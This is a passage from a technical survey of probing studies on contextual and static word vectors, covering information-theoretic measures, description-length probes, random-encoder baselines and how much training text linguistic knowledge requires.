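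Static vectors also did well by themselves. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place's name, and from these averages could predict 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the places' coordinates. Similar averages were used to identify which of twelve emotions a character in a story felt. They were right 41 to 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for guessing, although the stories never named the emotion.

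Much of Llama-2's remaining lead on places came from identifying what a name refers to. Barenholtz tested static vectors with a separate entry for each Wikipedia article, so the city of Washington and the president have different vectors. These vectors predicted 79 per cent of the variation in coordinates, compared with about 90 per cent for Llama-2 on the same places. They predicted the year a historical figure died about as well as Llama-2 did. But someone has to choose the right entry before using them, whereas a contextual model has to identify what the name refers to itself.

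Xue and colleagues found a similar benefit from separating a word's grammatical uses. They trained word2vec on text with part-of-speech tags, which gave the noun *run* and the verb *run* separate vectors. The correlation with human ratings of verb similarity rose by 0.02 to 0.03, while nouns gained little. Averaging each word's vectors removed most of the improvement. Here too, a tagger had to use the sentence to select the vector.

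Both results suggest that context often selects among a few known uses of a word. That works for names and parts of speech but not for semantic roles, because *Mary* is the same person whether she pushes or gets pushed. A place's coordinates don't change from sentence to sentence as a word's role does, so Barenholtz's results are more relevant to the gap on names than to the much wider one on core roles.

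The need for context also depends on the word. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) reports that in a small version of Llama 3.2, the static vectors of rarer words and words with specific meanings carry more information. It hypothesizes that common, vague words need to draw more information from their context. This agrees with the probe scores, where GloVe trails ELMo by much more when labelling the roles of prepositions than when labelling names.

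Word-level information persists in the upper layers of newer models. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, used linear probes to identify the input word from each layer of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the lowest layers, fell to its minimum around the middle, and partly recovered in the upper layers. They also found that two sentences with many words in common often had more similar vectors than two sentences with the same meaning. Even models trained to judge similarity in meaning did badly when only the relations changed, as when the subject and object swapped places.

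## The view that the gap measures ease of extraction, not information

Pimentel and colleagues reject an assumption shared by the two previous views, that a higher probe score means the vectors contain more information. ELMo computes its vectors from the sentence, so they can't contain information that the sentence lacks. If different sentences also always get different vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. This would be true whether the encoder was good, bad or untrained, so encoders could differ only in how easily a probe can extract the information.

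### Probing as an estimate of information

Pimentel and colleagues start from the uncertainty about a label before the probe receives any vector. This is the entropy

H(T) = −Σₜ p(t) log₂ p(t)

where p(t) is the share of cases with label t. For the 48 arc labels in their English data it comes to 4.48 bits, about the same as for a choice among 22 equally common labels. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the probe has the vector R. The difference is the mutual information between label and vector:

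I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

On this account, a probing experiment is an attempt to estimate I(T; R). Counting labels gives H(T). H(T | R) is harder, because it depends on the true probability p of each label given the vector, which nobody knows. A probe supplies its own probabilities q instead. Averaging −log₂ q over the correct labels gives the probe's cross-entropy, and

cross-entropy = H(T | R) + KL(p ‖ q)

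The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero for a perfect probe and positive for any other. Apart from sampling error, the cross-entropy is therefore never smaller than H(T | R), and the best probe gives the closest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex, although many researchers prefer simple ones. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with random sizes and settings and kept the best.

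They also saw no difference between a vector that encodes a structure and a probe that learns the task. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, disagree, and their objection follows from the same equation. Replacing H(T | R) with H(T) − I(T; R) gives

cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

A low cross-entropy can come from an informative vector, which makes the second term large, or from a well-fitted probe, which makes the third term small. These are different causes, even though a single probe score can't separate them.

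### Why an encoder cannot add information

The proof begins with the data-processing inequality, a standard result of information theory. For any function c,

I(T; R) ≥ I(T; c(R))

so processing can preserve information or lose it, but never create it. An encoder is a function of the sentence S, which means that its output can't be more informative about T than S is.

The second step needs an assumption: every contextual vector is unique. Two different sentences, or two positions in the same sentence, never produce the same vector. One could then, in principle, write a table that lists every possible vector next to the sentence it came from. Looking up a vector in this table is also a function, so the inequality applies again, this time in the opposite direction. The sentence can't be more informative than the vectors. Together the two steps give

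I(T; S) = I(T; BERT(S))

The proof doesn't depend on BERT's design or training, so the same equation holds for ELMo if its vectors are unique. It holds even for a single word's vector, since that vector also identifies the sentence and the word's position in it. In "Mary pushed John", ELMo's vector for *Mary* would be enough to identify the whole sentence.

GloVe violates the assumption because *Mary* has the same vector in every sentence, so the theorem doesn't show that GloVe and ELMo contain the same information. ELMo's vectors contain information that GloVe's lack, but this information is the rest of the sentence, and any encoder that gives a word a unique vector in each sentence would supply it equally well.

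Pimentel and colleagues call the assumption mild because there are infinitely more lists of real numbers than there are sentences, so two vectors would coincide with probability zero. This shows that an encoder could produce unique vectors, but not that it does. GloVe's vectors are also lists of real numbers, yet every occurrence of a word has the same one.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of the assumption for Transformers that process text from left to right. Two different texts produce the same final vector only if the model's weights lie in a set that random starting weights have zero probability of falling in, and ordinary training can't move the weights into that set. In a test with 100,000 texts, or about five billion pairs, no two texts had the same final vector in any of the models. An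 algorithm also recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error from the vectors at every position in one layer of GPT-2.

The proof doesn't cover ELMo or BERT, but lack of space is unlikely to prevent their vectors from encoding a whole sentence. An ELMo vector's 1,024 numbers take up 32,768 bits at 32-bit precision, and about 530 bits are enough to identify any sequence of 25 words from GloVe's vocabulary of 2.2 million.

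Vectors can be different and still very close together. In the first layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found between the vectors for two texts was 0.001. A real probe would probably never learn to use such a small difference, though a perfect one could. Kunz and Kuhlmann's probes identified the next word from ELMo's layer 1 only 44 per cent of the time, although the same vector should in theory be enough to identify the whole sentence.

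### The gain on English arc labels

To measure what context contributes, Pimentel and colleagues define the gain of a contextual vector R over a static vector c(R) for the same word:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their static vectors came from fastText, which builds a word's vector from vectors for the letter sequences in it. Their contextual vectors came from a multilingual version of BERT. As a further baseline, they let the probe learn its own vector for each word from scratch. For arc classification in English, where the probe receives a word and its head, the results were as follows:

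| Input to the probe | Uncertainty left (bits) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.48 | – |
| Word vectors learned by the probe | 1.35 | 72 |
| fastText | 1.00 | 78 |
| BERT | 0.45 | 91 |

BERT's gain over fastText is 0.55 bits. Pimentel and colleagues divide this by the original 4.48 bits and report that BERT provides at most 12 per cent more information than the baseline. Dividing the same gain by the 1.00 bit that fastText leaves unresolved gives 55 per cent.

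Both figures are correct. The 12 per cent is a share of all the uncertainty about arc labels, most of which disappears once the probe receives the two words. The label of an arc from *dog* to *the*, for example, can be predicted without context. Even vectors that resolved every remaining case would gain only 22 per cent on this scale. The 12 per cent is the better guide to how much of the task requires context. The 55 per cent is a share of the uncertainty that remained with the static vectors, and it is the better guide to how much BERT helps with the difficult cases. It is close to the 59 per cent of fastText's errors that BERT removes.

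With perfect probes, the gain would reveal nothing about BERT. A perfect probe extracts everything, so I(T; R) would equal I(T; S), and I(T; c(R)) would equal I(T; W), where W stands for the words that the probe receives. The gain would then be

I(T; S) − I(T; W) = I(T; S | W)

This is the amount of information that the sentence adds to the words. The vector R no longer appears in the formula, so the result would be a fact about English and its arc labels, and it would be the same for BERT, ELMo and a random encoder with unique vectors.

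Real probes are imperfect, and the gain that they measure is

measured gain = I(T; S | W) + KL(static) − KL(contextual)

where the last two terms are the shortfalls of the two probes. The gap between GloVe and ELMo therefore has two parts, although probing scores are not in bits and don't divide so neatly. One part is information that GloVe lacks and every contextual encoder has. The other is a difference in ease of extraction.

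Perfect probes would do equally well on GloVe and on ELMo's lexical layer, except on words missing from GloVe's table. On this view, the lexical layer's average lead of 6.3 points over GloVe therefore reflects ease of extraction. The view explains the larger BERT's lead over ELMo on the main coreference set the same way. Differences in information can account for only some of the rest of the gap between GloVe and ELMo, the part that comes from context.

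### Negative gains on parts of speech

On parts of speech, the measured gain was negative in 6 of 11 languages. In Turkish, 0.23 bits of uncertainty remained with fastText and 0.36 with BERT, a gain of −0.13 bits. The gain was small in English, at 0.16 bits, and was 0.02 bits in Czech, which had by far the most training data.

The true gain is never below zero, so the negative values must come from the probes. The Turkish probe on BERT must fall short of a perfect probe by at least 0.13 bits more than the probe on fastText does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the limited training data. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and a probe on BERT has to learn to recover that identity from vectors that change with every sentence. The Turkish probe had only about 38,000 training words to learn this from.

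Context also had little to add. Counts of how often each Turkish word occurs with each part of speech suggest that only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remain once the word is known. Such counts underestimate the true value when many words are rare, but they explain why a modest shortfall in the probe can exceed everything the rest of the sentence contributes.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged that BERT may make syntax easier to extract and called for a rigorous definition of ease, but didn't offer one. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) concluded that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate. They compared a document with an encrypted copy. Both contain the same information about the document's topic, since someone with unlimited time could break the code, but only the readable version is useful. An encoder does something similar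 to decryption when it turns a sentence into vectors from which a simple probe can read the syntax.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose Alice has both the vectors and the labels, and Bob has only the vectors. If both had the same trained probe, Alice would need one bit to send a label to which the probe gives a probability of 1/2, and ten bits if the probability is 1/1,024. A good probe therefore shortens the message, but Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits he needs to obtain it.

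The online code includes this cost indirectly. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels without any probe. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the total each time. The length of the whole message is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on the first i blocks. If a probe can learn the task from a few examples, the later blocks are cheap and the message is short.

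The variational code charges for the probe directly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E [ Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) ]

Here xᵢ is a vector and yᵢ is its label. α is a distribution over the probe's weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, β is the distribution after training, and E is the average over weights drawn from β. The first term is the number of bits needed to send the probe, and the second is the number needed to send the labels. Weights that needn't be precise take few bits, and training removes units that add more bits to the first term than they save in the second. A probe for parts of speech on ELMo's layer 1 started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and ended with 55 and 35.

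On parts of speech in the Penn Treebank, accuracy rises only from 93.7 per cent on ELMo's lexical layer to 97.5 on layer 1, while the online code shrinks from 173,000 bits to 96,000. Layer 2 is almost as accurate as layer 1, at 97.3 per cent, but its code is 115,000 bits long. Random labels fixed for each word type need far longer codes than real labels, even on the lexical layer, where probes predict the random labels more accurately than the real ones.

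Voita and Titov also applied the measure to Tenney and colleagues' edge-probing tasks. They compared ELMo with a random encoder that kept ELMo's trained lexical layer but had random weights above it. The lengths of the online codes, in thousands of bits, were:

| Task | Lexical layer | Layer 1, trained | Layer 1, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constituents | 1,149 | 570 | 1,081 |
| Semantic roles | 381 | 212 | 365 |
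| Arc classification | 175 | 74 | 106 |
| Coreference, main set | 60 | 51 | 65 |
| Named entities | 40 | 27 | 35 |
| Relation classification | 15.9 | 8.8 | 11.8 |

If the trained and random encoders both give each input a unique vector, their vectors carry the same information, and the difference in code length between them reflects only ease of extraction. On semantic roles, that difference is 153,000 bits, or about a quarter of a bit per decision. Voita and Titov attribute the difference between the lexical layer and trained ELMo partly to information that the lexical layer lacks. Missing information can lengthen the code, because no code can be shorter on average than the uncertainty that the vectors leave about the labels.

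The size of the training effect depends on the code. For semantic roles, random layers reduce code length relative to the lexical layer by 9 per cent as much as trained layers do under the online code, and by 57 per cent as much under the variational code. For arc labels the two codes give similar shares, 68 and 71 per cent. Voita and Titov's report that the codes agree is true of the overall trends, but not of how far a random encoder falls behind a trained one on roles and constituents.

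The scoring method probably accounts for a few points of some of the widest gaps in the original study, which reports F1. Tenney and colleagues' probe can leave an example without a label, while Voita and Titov's has to distribute a total probability of 1 over all the labels, and its accuracy depends only on the most likely one. With this change, the lexical layer scores 81.1 per cent on semantic roles, compared with an F1 of 74.1 in the original, and ELMo's layer 1 scores 91.9, compared with 90.1 for the original blend of layers. The gain from context therefore shrinks from 16 points to 11. On constituents it shrinks from 15.5 to 10.5, and on arc labels it hardly changes. GloVe's scores would presumably rise too, though Voita and Titov didn't test it.

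### How the amount of data changes the ranking

Code length depends on how fast a probe learns as well as how good its final result is, so the ranking of two kinds of vector can change with the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) illustrate this in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* with two extreme inputs. One is the answer with random errors. The other is raw data from which a probe can work out the exact answer once it has enough examples. The noisy answer is better on a small dataset, and the raw data is better on a large one.

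GloVe and ELMo could differ in a similar way. A probe can quickly learn a word's usual label from a static vector, but its performance has a limit that more data can't raise. With ELMo's longer and more variable vectors, the probe may need more examples to do well. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target loss in advance and measuring only what the probe needs to reach it. If the target is beyond the limit for static vectors, a probe on GloVe will fail however many examples it receives.

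*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) revised the original theory along these lines. It replaced the ideal observer, who knows all the true probabilities, with a learner that has seen only N labelled examples, and defined information as how much a vector reduces this learner's uncertainty. The data-processing inequality no longer holds under this measure, so an encoder can add information by putting the sentence into a form from which the learner can generalise. As N grows, the measure approaches ordinary mutual information, provided the learner's probes are flexible enough.

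They trained probes on anything from a single example to a whole corpus. With very few training examples for English arc labels, probes predicted worse with vectors from BERT and two of its successors than without any vectors, because the probes overfitted, whereas fastText's vectors still improved predictions. With more data, contextual vectors overtook fastText on English. Random static vectors slowly approached fastText on English parts of speech, as the theory predicts for two inputs that both identify the word.

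A shortage of training examples could therefore explain ELMo's poor result on the hard coreference set. But the theorem allows the same explanation for any failure of a contextual encoder, so the low score can't be used to test it. Training on a larger set of the same kind of examples could show whether the explanation is right.

Description length also grows with every label in the dataset, so totals from datasets of different sizes aren't comparable. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) adds that an online code can be too long just because the probe learns slowly at first, for example with a low learning rate. The paper proposes a measure of the structure that a model extracts from its training data and that also holds for new data. Researchers can compute this measure for a dataset of any size.

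### Usable information beyond a baseline

Hewitt and colleagues define ease by limiting the kind of probe. They choose a family V of probes, such as all linear ones, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest cross-entropy that any probe in the family can achieve:

H_V(T | R) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(T | R)]

The reduction from H_V(T) is the usable information in R, or V-information. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information, and the theorem applies. If V contains only linear probes, an encoder can increase usable information by rearranging what the sentence already contains. Unlike description length, V-information doesn't depend on how many examples it takes to find the best probe.

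They then correct the usual comparison with a baseline, which subtracts a static vector's score from a contextual vector's score. This subtraction penalises the contextual vector for anything that only the static one makes accessible. For example, a contextual vector might record a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word itself doesn't settle it. A probe would score lower on this vector than on a static one, even though the contextual vector supplies what the static one lacks.

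Conditional probing avoids the penalty by giving the probe both vectors. If B is the baseline and R the contextual vector, the measure is

score([B; R]) − score([B; 0])

where the semicolon joins two vectors and 0 is a vector of zeros that keeps the input the same length. Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo in this way with linear probes, using its lexical layer as the baseline. The usable information beyond the baseline, in bits, was:

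| Task | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Arc labels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The arc-label probe received only the dependent word, without its head, so its results can't be compared with Pimentel and colleagues' 0.55 bits. Context contributes four times as much to arc labels as to names, which matches the order of the gaps in the edge-probing scores.

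The correction is tiny for layer 1, because that layer keeps almost everything the lexical layer makes accessible. Simple subtraction therefore seems adequate for comparing ELMo with its own lexical layer. It might not be adequate for GloVe, whose vectors come from another source and may make some word meanings easier to extract than ELMo's do. Testing this would require a probe on the combined GloVe and ELMo vectors.

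Tenney and colleagues' comparison of CoVe with GloVe is almost the same as conditional probing with GloVe as the baseline, because CoVe's vectors include GloVe's. CoVe's lead in F1 therefore reflects the usable information it adds to GloVe. That lead is large on semantic roles and small on names.

The choice of V remains open. Hewitt and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the form in which a network stores a property. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show that the same choice affects a newer method for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers look for a mapping between the network's internal vectors and the algorithm's variables, then alter the vectors and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, unrestricted mappings can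 match any network to any algorithm. In their experiments, flexible mappings perfectly matched even language models with random weights to an algorithm for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. As training progressed, simpler mappings were enough, which fits the view that training mainly makes information easier to extract. They found no principled way to decide how simple a mapping should be.

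### Inductive bias

Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let the data choose the probe. They consider a vector and a type of probe together as one model and ask how probable the correct labels are under it, before any training. Averaging over all the weights θ that the probe might have gives

evidence = ∫ p(labels | vectors, θ) p(θ) dθ

A probe that is too simple gives the correct labels a low probability, and so does one that is too flexible, because it spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. The evidence is highest for the simplest probe that explains the data well. Immer and colleagues define the inductive bias of a kind of vector as the highest evidence that any probe in a broad family achieves with it. GloVe and ELMo could then each be tested with the probe that suits it best.

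The evidence is the probability of the whole set of labels, which equals the probability of the first label times that of the second given the first, and so on. The negative logarithm of this product is therefore the description length of the labels under an online code that updates the probe after every label.

Immer and colleagues compared fastText with multilingual BERT in English, German, Arabic, Turkish, Marathi and Chinese. In the single-word tasks, no word appeared in both the training and test data. FastText had the better inductive bias for tense, while BERT's was better for grammatical case in every language except Turkish, where fastText was better on all the single-word tasks. Turkish expresses much of its grammar through strings of suffixes, which fastText's letter sequences capture directly. BERT was better for arc labels in every language. Unlike some accuracy comparisons,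 the evidence never favoured random vectors over trained ones.

The best probe for fastText or BERT usually had at least one hidden layer, which is evidence against using linear probes alone to measure ease of extraction. But linear probes could also be too flexible, as when one trained to predict German parts of speech from BERT's vectors overfitted unless training kept its weights small.

FastText's successes don't carry over to GloVe, which ignores spelling. But ELMo's lexical layer should share much of fastText's advantage on tense or Turkish suffixes. Static vectors are at a disadvantage on arc labels even with the probe that suits them best.

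*Pareto Probing* (2020) reached a similar result by scoring probes on both accuracy and simplicity. On simple tasks such as labelling parts of speech, fastText seemed to encode more about word forms and grammar than BERT. When the probes had to produce a complete dependency parse, contextual vectors did much better. Pimentel and Cotterell replied that simple tasks are also informative when training examples are scarce, because even parts of speech are then hard to learn.

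## Is the advantage learned, or does any network that reads the sentence have it?

A bidirectional LSTM with random weights has learned nothing about language, but its vector for *Mary* in "Mary pushed John" still depends on *pushed* and *John*, because the right-to-left network processes those words first. With enough labelled sentences, a probe could learn to use that dependence to tell Mary's role here from her role in "John pushed Mary". ELMo could therefore outscore GloVe just because its vector for each word depends on the rest of the sentence, while the probe learns all the grammar.

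Researchers test whether the advantage is learned by using random encoders, which have the same design as a trained encoder but not its weights. If a random encoder scores as high as the trained one, the design explains the advantage. If it scores no higher than static vectors, training explains it. Published results fall between these extremes and vary with how much of the encoder is random, the kind of probe, and how many labelled examples the probe gets.

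Engineers used untrained networks before ELMo. In reservoir computing, they keep the weights of a random recurrent network fixed and train only the classifier that uses its output. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) reports that LSTM sentence encoders capture some linguistic properties before any training, and *No Training Required* (2019) adds that random recurrent encoders preserve word order.

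### Untrained LSTMs with many labels and with few

Zhang and Bowman compared trained LSTM encoders with two that had entirely random weights. They trained an MLP probe with a 1,000-unit hidden layer to predict parts of speech or supertags in newspaper text, using all, a tenth or a hundredth of the labelled sentences. The table gives accuracy for three methods: always choosing a word's most frequent label, probing layer 1 of the better random encoder, and probing the better layer of a bidirectional language model. They trained this language model, which resembles ELMo, on 63 million sentences.

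| Task and share of labels | Most frequent label (%) | Random encoder (%) | Trained encoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech, 1/10 | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech, 1/100 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 1/10 | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1/100 | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the labels, the random encoder beats the most-frequent-label baseline by 14 points on supertags, which is nearly two thirds of the trained encoder's lead. With a tenth of the labels, the random encoder's lead shrinks to 9 points, and with a hundredth it disappears. The trained encoder's lead stays between 21 and 22 points throughout.

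Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the random encoder was memorising which labels go with which combinations of neighbouring words, which takes many examples. To test whether random vectors contain the information needed for this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a single vector, choosing among about 1,000 words of medium frequency. The probes did better on random encoders than on any trained one. The best trained encoders still did better on parts of speech and supertags, so their vectors must contain something more useful for those tasks than the identities of nearby words.

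This counts against Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis. If probes used only the identities of nearby words, the encoder that best preserves those identities should score highest. But the word-naming test left out the most common words, such as *the* and *of*, which are especially informative about grammar.

Training doesn't guarantee an advantage, either. Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders, trained to reproduce their input sentences, reached at most 84.5 per cent on supertags with all the labels, slightly less than the random encoder. Their left-to-right language model reached 84.9 per cent after training on 63 million sentences. The random encoder had access to later words, which the language model lacked, and with all the labels that access helped about as much as the training did. With a hundredth of the labels, the language model was 14 points ahead of the random encoder.

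### Random layers over trained and untrained word vectors

Tenney and colleagues kept ELMo's trained lexical layer and replaced all the weights above it with random orthonormal matrices. A square orthonormal matrix rotates a vector without stretching it, so it scrambles information without destroying it. The random layers scored significantly higher than the lexical layer alone, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 per cent of full ELMo's improvement over that layer. The improvement averages 9.1 points, so training the upper layers adds more than 6 points and their design adds fewer than 3.

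The convolution over one neighbour on each side did far better, closing 72 per cent of the same gap. The random encoder has access to the whole sentence but mixes its words in a fixed way, whereas the convolution learns from the labels which neighbours matter. On arc labels, both models' scores fell rapidly with distance, so full ELMo's strength on long arcs must come from training rather than from its design.

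Liu and colleagues went further and left the lexical layer untrained as well. With their linear probe, the scores were as follows, where the blend is a learned mixture of all three layers:

| Task | Random, layer 0 | Random, layer 1 | Random, blend | GloVe | Trained, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine tasks | 52.1 | 39.3 | 54.4 | 60.6 | 79.1 |
| Arc classification, web text | 66.3 | 56.7 | 70.6 | 72.7 | 93.0 |
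| Arc prediction, web text | 73.8 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 73.9 | 86.5 |
| Named entities | 24.7 | 0.0 | 34.3 | 53.2 | 82.9 |
| Coreference | 66.3 | 62.8 | 69.7 | 73.0 | 71.3 |

Here the random encoder does worse than GloVe, and its upper layers do worse than its own lexical layer. The zero on named entities lowers the average. Most words aren't part of a name, and the probe apparently learned to label every word as not part of one. But layer 2, which also scored zero on names, trails GloVe on every other task in the average too. A random LSTM adds information about neighbours to a word's vector, which makes the word itself harder for a linear probe to identify. The blend avoids part of this problem because it includes the lexical layer, and on arc labels it comes within about 2 points of GloVe.

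With this probe, training ELMo's upper layers improves the coreference score only a little. The trained blend scores 73.2 and the random one 69.7.

The three studies are compatible, because their random encoders started from different word vectors and fed different probes. Random layers can't make the vectors of similar words similar, so the result depends heavily on the layer below. Tenney and colleagues' random encoder had good word vectors, unlike Liu and colleagues'. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probing accuracy dropped sharply for all its models when they started from random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, even though their upper layers were trained.

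Zhang and Bowman's random encoders had no trained word vectors either, but their MLP probe could memorise combinations of words that a linear probe can't. *Probing Across Time* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect with RoBERTa. In a pilot study, MLP probes scored much higher than linear ones even on a random version of the model, and sometimes came close to the highest scores.

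The kind of network also matters. *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) tested random versions of two multilingual Transformers. Probes on these models beat a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer but fell far below probes on the trained models, and they relied mostly on which words were present and hardly at all on their order. A random LSTM transforms its state at every step, so a word affects the vector one position away differently from the vector three positions away. A random Transformer probably gives all words similar weight, which would make their order harder to recover. This difference could help explain why Hewitt and Manning's random ELMo recovered more syntactic links than a chain that joins each word to the next.

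### Repeated items in the test sets

A probe can do well on a random encoder if it only has to recognise words from its training data. A test item is memorisable if it also occurs in the training data with only one label. Across the 17 datasets that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined, the share of memorisable items ranges from 3.4 per cent for relation classification to 98.1 per cent for parts of speech in OntoNotes.

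They then trained probes on the top layer of the 12-layer BERT and on the same layer of a version whose weights were all random. The table gives the linear probe's accuracy on all test items and on the filtered set, which excludes memorisable items. The figures for all items are calculated from the percentage drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report.

| Task | BERT, all | Random, all | Gap | BERT, filtered | Random, filtered | Gap |
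|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 92.9 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 88.0 | 35.8 | 52.1 |
| Arc classification, Penn Treebank | 86.6 | 52.6 | 34.0 | 78.6 | 33.6 | 45.0 |
| Relation classification | 56.2 | 22.6 | 33.6 | 55.1 | 22.4 | 32.7 |
| Constituents | 71.7 | 46.2 | 25.5 | 62.2 | 38.2 | 24.0 |
| Semantic roles | 73.3 | 51.0 | 22.3 | 67.8 | 44.5 | 23.3 |
| Arc prediction, Penn Treebank | 68.9 | 66.3 | 2.6 | 64.5 | 63.1 | 1.3 |

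On names and arc labels, filtering out repeated items lowers the random encoder's score far more than BERT's, so the random encoder's probe had relied more on memorization. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that repetition largely explains why random encoders had seemed almost as good as trained ones, and that simple probes can reveal the difference once the repeated items are removed.

Their figures only partly support this conclusion. Before the filtering, the random encoder was already 42 points behind on names and 22 on roles. The filtering barely changes the gap on roles, constituents and relations. With an MLP probe, it widens the gap on roles somewhat more, from 25 points to 29.

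Ray Choudhury and Kalra contrast their results with those of Voita and Titov, who found no significant difference in accuracy between trained and random encoders on four of seven datasets, although the description lengths differed. But Voita and Titov's random encoder kept ELMo's trained lexical layer, while the random BERT kept no trained weights. That difference could explain much of the disagreement, even if repetition played no part.

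The tiny gap on arc prediction probably comes from the probe. It is linear and receives the average of the two words' vectors, so it can only add up a separate contribution from each word. It can learn that verbs are often heads, but not whether two particular words belong together. Liu and colleagues' linear probe also received the product of the two vectors, and on the top layer of the same BERT it reached 85.9 per cent on the unfiltered test. An MLP probe can relate the two words even from their average, and it raises the filtered scores to 86.7 per cent for BERT and 80.1 for the random encoder. A random encoder therefore seems to provide much of what this task requires, perhaps because the randomly chosen false heads are often easy to reject.

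On the main coreference set, Ray Choudhury and Kalra balanced the true and false pairs instead of filtering them. BERT scored 70.5 per cent with a linear probe and 85.9 with an MLP, compared with 60.4 and 73.1 for the random encoder. On the hard set, the random encoder scored at chance with both probes, and BERT beat chance only with the MLP, scoring 59.9 per cent.

The filter may not work quite as described. Jurafsky and Martin report that ambiguous words make up more than half of running English text, so 98 per cent of the words in a test set can't have had only one part of speech in the training data. The 98 per cent probably includes words that had several labels in training, one of them correct. If so, the filtered set contains only new items and items whose correct label never occurred with the same words in training. That would be an unusually hard test for any encoder whose vectors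 mainly identify the word.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra didn't test GloVe, and the random encoder is a poor substitute for it. In a random BERT, the vector for a new surname doesn't systematically resemble the vectors of other surnames, so the probe can do little better than chance. GloVe has entries for many surnames that are missing from a probe's training data, and their vectors are similar to those of surnames in that data. The 52-point gap on filtered names therefore reflects what BERT learned about both words and sentences, and GloVe would probably close a good part of it.

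### How much text the advantage requires

Varying the amount of training text with the design fixed also isolates the effect of learning. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) ran Tenney and colleagues' tests on versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words, and on versions with random weights. They rescaled each task so that the worst model, usually a random one, scored 0 and the best scored 1.

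Scores rise fastest at around 1 million words of training data. The fitted curve reaches 90 per cent of the attainable improvement with fewer than 20 million words. Syntactic tasks reach that level with about 10 million, while semantic tasks still improve slightly after 100 million. But on the hard coreference set, scores rise clearly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

If LSTMs follow a similar curve, ELMo's 800 million training tokens were far more than it needed for syntax but too few for the hard coreference set, where it scored near chance. The curve may also explain why GloVe's 840 billion tokens gave it no advantage on syntax, since an encoder that learns from whole sentences gets most of the benefit from a tiny fraction of that amount.

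Zhang and colleagues found a similar curve on BLiMP's sentence pairs, which need no probe. Trained on 100 million words, RoBERTa came within 9 points of human accuracy. It learned subject-verb agreement almost completely from 10 million words, but needed up to 100 million for questions such as "Which bikes is John fixing?", where related words can be far apart. On broader tests of language understanding, most of the improvement came after the first billion words.

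Zhang and Bowman's language models levelled off early too. Their accuracy on supertags was 92.5 per cent after training on 1 million sentences and 93.1 per cent after 63 million. *Probing Across Time* applies linear probes to a single RoBERTa at 62 points in its training. The model made 97 per cent of its improvement on the linguistic tasks in the first fifth of the training steps, but needed more than half of the steps to do the same on most tests of factual and commonsense knowledge. Tripling the amount of Wikipedia text made little difference to the final scores, but adding news and stories improved them.

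Liu and colleagues' ELMo models show the same early rise. Training on the Penn Treebank's million words raised layer 1's average from 39.3 with random weights to 65.9, two thirds of the way to the standard ELMo's average. The contextual layers did not yet score higher than layer 0. Liu and colleagues infer that a language model's vectors first become useful because of the information they contain about individual words.

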